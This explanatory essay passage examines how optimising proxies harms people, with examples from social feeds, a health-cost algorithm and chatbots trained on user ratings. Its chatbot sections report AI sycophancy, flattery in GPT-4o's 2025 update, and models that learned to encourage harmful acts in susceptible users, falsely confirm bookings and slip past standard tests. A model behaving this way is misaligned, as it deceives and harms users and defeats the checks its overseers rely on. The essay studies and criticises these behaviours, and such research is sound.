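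Nobody used either of these feeds. They were rearrangements of about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform choosing from millions might get different results. The tilt is still a useful warning about using stated preferences as an objective, because a user who enjoys insults aimed at her opponents gets what she asked for while other people bear some of the harm.

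### Changing the feeds

Later researchers tested reordered feeds on people as they browsed. A browser extension can reorder a page before the user sees it, so the researchers did not need the platforms to take part.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. A browser extension used a language model to score political posts for eight signs of partisan animosity or hostility to democracy, then moved the worst posts down for some people and added more of them for others. After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported about five points less anger, out of 100,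 while scrolling, but that difference had gone by the survey after the experiment. Reposting, favouriting and time on the site did not change significantly.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. It compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives, which promoted, for example, posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, or news from credible sources. Across the five alternatives combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of Reddit by 0.2, while use of X rose by 0.32.

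The same people's well-being did not detectably change, and they reported more negative experiences on social media. A ranking can therefore succeed on a carefully chosen measure of social good without improving users' own lives, and it can even make their time online less pleasant. The effects may be small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers. Many participants also did not answer the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups.

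Stray and colleagues cite earlier work with Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which researchers reduced reshares, the feature that Facebook's internal memos had blamed, but political attitudes did not measurably change. This is possibly because the rest of the platform kept its usual ranking, so publishers had as much reason as ever to write angry posts. An experiment on some users' feeds cannot show what would happen if everyone's incentives changed.

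### The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

Averages over thousands of adults can also hide serious harm to a few young people. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The case concerned how the apps worked rather than what other people had posted on them. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users of the risks. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%.

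The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reports that Kaley started on YouTube at six and on Instagram at nine. It also reports that her lawyers showed the jury an internal Meta document recording that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. Those returns would have counted as a success on a measure of user retention, even though Instagram's minimum age was 13.

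The defence blamed Kaley's troubles on alleged abuse by her parents and questioned whether social media addiction is a valid scientific idea (FOX 11, *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial*, 2026). The jurors were not unanimous. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

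The verdict shows that courts may treat the choice of what to optimise as a design decision for which a company is answerable. But the jury found a company liable to one person and did not estimate the product's effect on everyone else. The case is also weak evidence about carefully chosen proxies, because nobody chose engagement as a measure of what is good for a nine-year-old.

### Cost as a stand-in for sickness

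American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. The software commonly predicts how much each patient's care will cost in the following year. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

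The reasoning behind this is sensible, since sicker people generally need more care and care costs money. But Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that it fails badly for Black patients. They obtained medical records and one widely used tool's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

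The tool predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. Someone who cannot get time off work, or who distrusts doctors, may be very ill and still generate few bills. The tool did not use race as an input, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

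Next they trained three new predictors in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one had to predict. The results for patients at or above the 97th percentile were:

| Trained to predict | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
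| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three are defensible measures of need, and choosing between them nearly doubles the number of Black patients who get help.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers developed a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

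This is the most encouraging result in the three cases, because a better proxy removed most of the measured harm without weakening the optimisation. However, the 84% comes from recalculated scores, not from patients who became healthier, and the measure used to judge the improvement resembles part of the new target. A count of conditions also misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be most common among people who struggle to get care. Nobody was gaming the score in the way that publishers rewrote their posts to suit Facebook's algorithm, so a corrected target is more likely to stay corrected.

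### Who noticed, and how long it took

The optimised figures looked good throughout, as the walking coach's step count did. Facebook had more daily users, Twitter's users were spending longer on the site, and the health tools predicted cost accurately. Cost prediction was also how the Society of Actuaries judged ten leading health tools when it compared them in 2016. To find the problem in each case, someone had to use a measure that the system was not trained on: a survey of users, a rating of each tweet, or a blood test.

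Facebook employees had such a measure within about six months. The company did not weaken the reshare boost, even for civic and health posts, until the spring of 2020, more than two years after launch, so most of the delay came after the warning. In health care, the warning predated the software. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that the system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. The manufacturer had the data to check its own tool, and did so after outsiders showed it their results. Kaley was nine when she joined Instagram and 20 when the jury reached its verdict, too late to count as *timely correction* for her.

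Having a person review each decision did not solve the problem either. Doctors at the hospital saw patients' records and made many of the final enrolment decisions. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%. A doctor looking at one file can see that the patient is ill, but the file doesn't show that thousands of equally ill patients never reached the top of the list.

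## What happens when chatbots are trained on what users approve of?

Facebook had to infer from comments and reshares what was good for its users, but a chatbot company can ask its users directly. ChatGPT, for example, lets people give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rating comes from the person the answer was meant to help and costs the company almost nothing to collect. However, it only records whether that person liked the answer when they read it, and most people like being told they are right.

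Training a chatbot on people's ratings can make it sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or praises users without justification because people rate such responses well.

### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he walked out of his sister's wedding because she had seated him next to his ex-wife, and asks whether he did the right thing. Chatbots generate their words partly at random, so it might tell him he was right to protect himself, or it might suggest that he ring his sister and apologise. He presses thumbs-up if he gets the reassuring answer, but presses thumbs-down or closes the window if he gets the other.

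The company uses many of these ratings as a reward to train the model, much as it uses raters' choices in RLHF. It then releases the updated model, collects ratings of the new answers, and trains it again. If users like agreeable answers slightly more often than other answers, each round makes agreeable answers a little more common, even if nobody at the company wants an agreeable model.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute much of the problem to timing. Users rate an exchange when it ends, but the man's regret, or his reconciliation with his sister, comes months later if at all. By then the company can't tell which of his conversations contributed to it, so training relies on ratings, which are plentiful. Ratings also leave out everyone except the user, even though the sister has as much at stake in the answer as he does.

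Paid raters in RLHF can be flattered too. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it what pleases raters on average. Users, however, have often described themselves at length before rating an answer, so training on their ratings can teach the model which kinds of people reward which kinds of answers.

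### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By the next day all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o users had the update. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

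OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals that measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of the model's memory of a user, and an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

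For example, suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The order flips when the weight passes one third, even though neither signal has changed and both still carry useful information.

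OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data are a likely but unproven cause of the flattery. In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The update had passed most of its checks. It did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with those of the existing version. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy. Some were more worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy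 and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few testers' unease. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test added little independent evidence because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn thumbs-ups. The testers' impressions were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or a fixed list of questions.

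OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and revise its use of feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI did much better than Facebook on *timely correction*, because it started to reverse the update within four days. But the flattery was also easy to notice, because it showed up in single conversations. Two days of monitoring would probably have missed a fault that takes a month to develop.

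### Learning whom to flatter

The GPT-4o update combined several changes and went out to all users. To isolate the effect of user ratings, Williams and colleagues trained models on those ratings alone. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users. The conversations covered four kinds of request: emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky decision, and political questions.

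In the support conversations, the simulated users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them, sometimes with practical tips. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see that. The trained chatbot either told users it had booked their tickets or tried to talk them out of the trip.

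It's not very surprising that a model learns to please users who reward bad advice. In the more important experiment, 98% of the simulated users seeking support rated harmful encouragement badly and only 2% rewarded it. The trained model gave proper advice to the large majority and harmful encouragement to the susceptible few. It could tell the two groups apart by cues in what users had told it about themselves, even when these descriptions didn't state that the susceptible users were gullible.

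Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and with 2% of users susceptible there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training generally helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead.

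When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so this is poor evidence that the model intended to manipulate. But it does mean developers can't treat a model's stated concern for the user as a sign that its training went well.

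Williams and colleagues simulated the users in these experiments and decided what the susceptible ones would reward. They concede that their set-up for risky decisions was unrealistic. The results show what training does if some users rate this way, but not how many people actually do. That number matters less given the 2% experiment, where a small minority was enough to produce the effect.

### Advice about quarrels

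Commercial chatbots agree with people more than other people do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 questions and statements about people's personal lives. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than humans did. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

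Redditors can be harsh, so a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong, but inconsistency is harder to excuse. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark described in *When the market asks no price*, tests models on both sides of the same moral conflict, and they affirmed both in 48% of cases. If the man from the wedding and his sister each consulted such a model, it might well tell both they were right.

Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family, which are old by late-2026 standards, so these percentages don't measure current products. A low score from a newer model would be welcome but not conclusive, because the standard tests registered so little in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

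Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether agreement does any harm. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that the Reddit forum had decided against them, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' behaviour about as often as leading commercial products did, and the other disapproved.

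People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where belief in being right rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to repair fell by 28% and 21%. In messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

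Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the endorsing chatbot more, and said they were more likely to use it again. If a company had used those ratings as its reward, training would have favoured the version that left people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised its ratings, but people who believed it came from an AI were swayed just as much. A friendlier tone did not change the effect on their judgment.

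These controlled experiments compared different replies, so they are good evidence that the replies caused the differences. But Cheng and colleagues tested only replies that endorsed or disapproved, partly because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and not from flattery making them confident. In the live conversations, the researchers also heard only one side of each quarrel, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The main outcomes were intentions reported straight after a single session, so nobody knows how many relationships went unrepaired.

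### Advice that people follow

People do act on what chatbots suggest. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed its advice about hobbies.

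Participants followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. They were slightly more likely to follow advice when the model had information about them (77.7% versus 73.6%). However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

Following the advice did not make people better off than talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood and mental health into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, and two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference. Those who had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who had followed tips about their hobbies. The researchers didn't assign anyone to follow advice, so this may only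 show that people who are ready to make a change both take advice and feel better.

The trial compares two uses of a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether either is better than talking to a friend or to nobody. It also used a filter to remove harmful replies before anyone saw them, although there were few to remove. A later inspection found that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful.

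The researchers also looked for people whose depression or anxiety had become markedly worse, and found them at similar rates, about 6% to 8%, in every group. This is reassuring about common harms from one short conversation, but much less so about rare ones. If the advice seriously harmed one person in a thousand, a trial of this size would include about two such people.

Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of much worse cases, in which a chatbot kept affirming someone's ideas for days or weeks as those ideas grew more detached from reality and the person stopped sleeping or withdrew from their family. Such reports can't establish how often this happens, or whether the person would have become ill anyway. But the cases resemble what one would expect from a system that harms a small minority of users and treats everyone else well, and a single-session trial would miss them.

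### A month with a friendly chatbot

The most direct evidence about longer use comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how much they behaved like someone seeking a relationship. To vary this behavior, they used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model joke, talk about its supposed feelings and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

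The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points, because people found the relationship-seeking chatbots less engaging over time and the others more so. They never found the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful. A company that trained on first-session ratings would be rewarding an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained by the twentieth.

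Attachment did not fade in the same way. When asked each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, users of the friendly versions reported six points more sadness on average, and the difference grew over the month. Everyone felt less understood as the weeks passed, but the decline was faster among users of the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists also find in addiction. The differences are small, though, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they would soon lose the chatbot. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

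People liked moderately friendly versions best and were put off by extremely friendly ones, so training on their approval would probably not produce an ever more gushing chatbot. But attachment also peaked at a moderate level, so training on approval would push a chatbot towards roughly the behaviour that people find hardest to give up. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

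### Loneliness

Chatbots can make lonely people feel better, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas, who studies the subject at Harvard Business School, says in Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot, and that the loneliest benefit most. The relief recurs each day for a week, but people don't start the next day any less lonely. 24.kg's *Ученые доказали способность ИИ-компаньонов снижать чувство одиночества* reports similar results from five British and American studies with 1,447 participants. Chatbots reduced loneliness when people found them attentive, and helped most during upheavals such as moving house.

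In the same Harvard discussion, the chaplain Greg Epstein objected that if relief is gone by morning and people come back for more, that suggests the technology is addictive. This pattern alone doesn't show addiction, since the benefit of a hot meal also wears off by morning. The worry is justified if chatbots replace things that would have helped for longer.

Two experiments suggest that they might. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a study led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, in which nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting to a very supportive AI companion, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal. This doesn't contradict De Freitas, because comfort that lasts an hour might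 not show up in a questionnaire two weeks later. But it does show that texting another student, even a stranger, was a better option for lonely students than the companion.

The other experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.03 and p = 0.02 for the two loneliness results, where researchers usually require less than 0.05), and participants knew which group they were in.

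Flattery is an unlikely explanation for this result, because 84.4% of the participants mostly used AI to get things done. Some said they had asked other people for help when they went without it. A chatbot that answers questions well could therefore leave its users lonelier. They would still have good reason to approve of its answers, so their ratings wouldn't reflect the conversations with colleagues that it replaced.

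The studies that have drawn the most press attention provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. In August 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study of Character.AI, a service where people design and talk to artificial characters. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers surveyed more than 1,000 users and analysed conversations. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower well-being. People who were more willing to tell the chatbot sensitive things also tended to have lower well-being.

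SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) takes this to mean that confiding in a chatbot has the opposite effect to confiding in a friend. The study can't show that, because unhappy people with nobody to talk to are the people you would expect to confide in a chatbot.

A study at Aalto University in Finland addresses part of this problem by following people over time. According to Rambler's *Ученые проверили, спасает ли дружба с ИИ от одиночества*, the researchers examined Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika from the year before they started using it and the year after, and compared these with other Reddit users' posts. After people started using Replika, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. But in interviews, 18 users said they had turned to AI during loneliness, bereavement or a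 break-up. Someone whose marriage has just ended may both download Replika and become depressed, and a comparison with other Reddit users won't fully separate the app's effect from the divorce's.

### When the warmth goes

Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold. They also point to coverage of people who mourned GPT-4o after its successor, GPT-5, arrived. That many people were unhappy to lose a chatbot that flattered them suggests that their approval was not simply misleading.

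One explanation is that these users had become attached to something that did them little good. This fits the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, in which sadness at parting rose when people were about to lose access. The experiment also suggests that some of the complaints would fade, because participants assigned to a cold chatbot liked it more as the month went on. However, those participants had never had a favourite taken away. For someone who is housebound or has just lost a partner, an hour of comfort every evening may be worth having even if the loneliness always returns, and a hedonist would count each hour as a benefit. The company would get the same thumbs-down whether a person had lost a real comfort or just missed being flattered.

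## Why does pushing on a good measure eventually make things worse?

Facebook's comment counts and OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings both carried information about what people valued, but both companies ran into trouble after optimising for them. Mathematical models offer two explanations. Optimisation can take resources away from goods that the measure leaves out, or it can select the cases where the measure is most wrong. The models also describe conditions under which a flawed measure does no harm.

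### Goods that the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose proxy objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person wants more of every feature, but the features compete for limited resources, which the model represents with a cost function C. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and increasing any feature raises the cost. Each feature also has a minimum value.

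The robot gradually changes the world to raise its proxy score. By the first theorem, if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the robot has finished while some feature the proxy doesn't mention is still above its floor. Lowering that feature a little wouldn't affect the proxy score, and it would free some resources. The robot could raise the score by using them on a feature the proxy does mention, so it can't have finished until every unmentioned feature is at its floor.

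Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the proxy.

Suppose none of the feed's four scores can fall below zero, and they start at 2, 2, 6 and 7, for a total of 17. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and engagement quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total falls to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total rose, levelled off and then dropped. They tried every pair of features as the proxy, and each eventually left the designers worse off than when they started.

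### The same proxy from two starting points

The first theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad, since the gains in the mentioned features might be worth the losses. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, has an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), that shows both possibilities. True value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the possible states are those where

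2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice the resources of the one before. The best possible state splits the resources equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. That makes x and y about 3.32 each, for a total of 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising happiness pushes beauty, y, down to 0. Since 2^0 = 1, this leaves 19 for happiness, so x = log₂ 19, or about 4.25. A world that started at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, has lost 1.75, while one that started at (2, 2), with a true value of 4, has gained 0.25.

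Neth doesn't specify the route. If the optimiser uses up spare resources before it takes any away from beauty, true value changes as follows:

| Start (happiness, beauty) | True value at the start | When spare resources run out | At the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Both worlds improve and then get worse. From (2, 2), the optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, but adding the last quarter of a unit of happiness eliminates both units of beauty. Stopping at 4 would have left a gain of 2.

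The system could take other routes. The theorem covers only the final state, so it doesn't determine which route the system will take or when the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case it begins at once, because a robot could give up a great deal of a feature its objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. A real system might stop far short of the maximum and never do any harm. Neth accepts that these are long-run results and that predicting short-run failure would require stronger assumptions about how the system optimises.

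### When is the loss certain?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, on harm, shows that maximising any incomplete proxy will push true value below any level you name, if a condition called compactness holds and some feature missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum value. Compactness requires that, for every level of true value, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level.

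The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, lists assumptions that are enough for this result. The main ones are that each feature has diminishing returns and that its costs and benefits don't depend on the amounts of the other features.

Neth objects that the result depends mostly on the condition about the floor. The happiness-and-beauty example satisfies compactness, yet the world that starts at (2, 2) still gains, because beauty can't go below zero. If beauty could fall to −5, the proxy's maximum would have a true value of about −0.7, and both worlds would lose. So we can't tell from compactness alone whether a particular proxy will do harm.

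His other objection is that compactness excludes any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get. If we rescale true value to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states, compactness fails, but the world that starts at (3, 3) still ends up worse off.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. One, Minimal Balance, requires every best possible state to keep at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. The example satisfies this because its best state has 3.32 units of beauty. The first theorem shows that every unmentioned feature is at its floor when the proxy is maximized, so if Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's maximum can't be the best possible state.

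Actual Balance is a stronger condition on the current world. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and that every state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. The world at (3, 3) meets this condition because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but the world at (2, 2) does not meet it. When Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

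Each condition guarantees a particular kind of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best possible state minus the value at the proxy's maximum, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the value at the start minus the value at the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). A positive ideal loss means the proxy has failed the standard of *no divergence*, and a positive actual loss means it has failed *no net harm*. Finding and maximising the true objective would be worthwhile if doing so used up less value than the ideal loss of about 2.4 units.

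Actual Balance nearly assumes the harm it is supposed to explain, but it does give developers a concrete question to ask. The developer of a companion app trained on user satisfaction might ask whether any amount of satisfaction could make up for users losing all their friends. If the answer is no, and nobody replaces the proxy or stops the training, enough optimization pressure will do harm. Neth thinks the world is usually well-rounded enough for the condition to hold. That seems least likely where people start out badly off, as in the world at (2, 2).

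His condition also requires only a ranking of states, which can have gaps, and not a precise number for anyone's values. It therefore still applies if people have no single true value function, as long as the reasonable interpretations of their values agree that the final state is worse.

### Goods that depend on each other

In this model, lowering one feature always frees resources for the others, but real goods often support each other. The walking coach can't ruin a man's knee completely without losing his steps, and it can't keep him awake all night without making him too tired to walk the next day. A well-designed step maximiser would protect his knee and his sleep to some extent, even though its objective includes neither.

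That protection is limited, because the app's objective rewards better sleep only while it adds steps. It doesn't reward protecting things that don't help him walk, such as an evening sitting with his brother. So the first theorem still applies to goods that only compete with the proxy, though not to goods the proxy depends on.

The problem gets worse when the value of one good depends on how much there is of another. Suppose that happiness is worth little in an ugly world and beauty is worth little to miserable people, so that true value is x times y instead of x plus y. Maximizing the proxy then reduces true value from 4 at the starting point (2, 2) to zero. Neth points out that the proof of the first theorem only needs the proxy to increase with the features it mentions, so the theorem applies whatever the true objective looks like.

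### Choosing the largest errors

A measure can also fail simply because it contains errors, even if it leaves out no competing good. In the opening section's bell-curve model, where M = G + error, cases with M = 4 have an average G of only 2, and cases with M = 10 have an average G of 5. Selecting harder for M in this model always raises the average G, but that average always falls short of M.

The result depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a company generates many answers with a chatbot and keeps those that score above some bar. The quality of the answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores them perfectly, except that one answer in a thousand happens to contain a phrase that adds 20 points to its score without affecting its quality.

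| Bar | Average quality of answers kept | Share containing the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.27 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.89 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 99.97% |

Raising the bar works at first because good answers are much more common than lucky ones. But excellent answers quickly become rare as the bar rises, while the phrase stays just as common. By the time the bar reaches 5, the company is choosing answers almost entirely because they contain the phrase, and those answers are no better than ones picked at random.

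If there were only one such phrase, a bar above 20 would start to select for quality again. Raising the bar doesn't solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed, because an even larger error is always possible. Formally, an error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Power laws, which economists often find in financial data, are heavy-tailed, while bell curves are light-tailed.

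El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens for several combinations of goal and error, assuming that the two are independent. In one case, the goal G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which is on the border between light and heavy tails. Selecting harder raises G at first and then makes no difference, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

In another case, the errors follow a power law instead of an exponential distribution. G rises, then falls sharply back to its average without selection. This is the strong form, in which extra selection removes the gain it had produced. It happens because, under a power law, the larger the error an option needs to clear the bar, the further it typically overshoots. Suppose the average overshoot is half the error needed, and the bar is at 10. An option with G = 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if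 it clears the bar, its expected score is 15. An option with G = 1 needs an error of only 9, and its expected score is 14.5. Among the options that clear the bar, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

A high correlation between the measure and the goal gives less protection than one might expect. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If G also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When extreme quality is more common than extreme error, the measure works better as selection becomes stricter.

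### Errors that depend on quality

In these examples, selection at worst returns G to its starting average. The same holds whenever the error is independent of G and selection keeps every option that scores above a threshold. A better option needs less luck to pass than a worse one, so the options that pass can't be worse on average than the whole group. Independent error can remove all the benefit of selection, but it can't violate *no net harm* on average.

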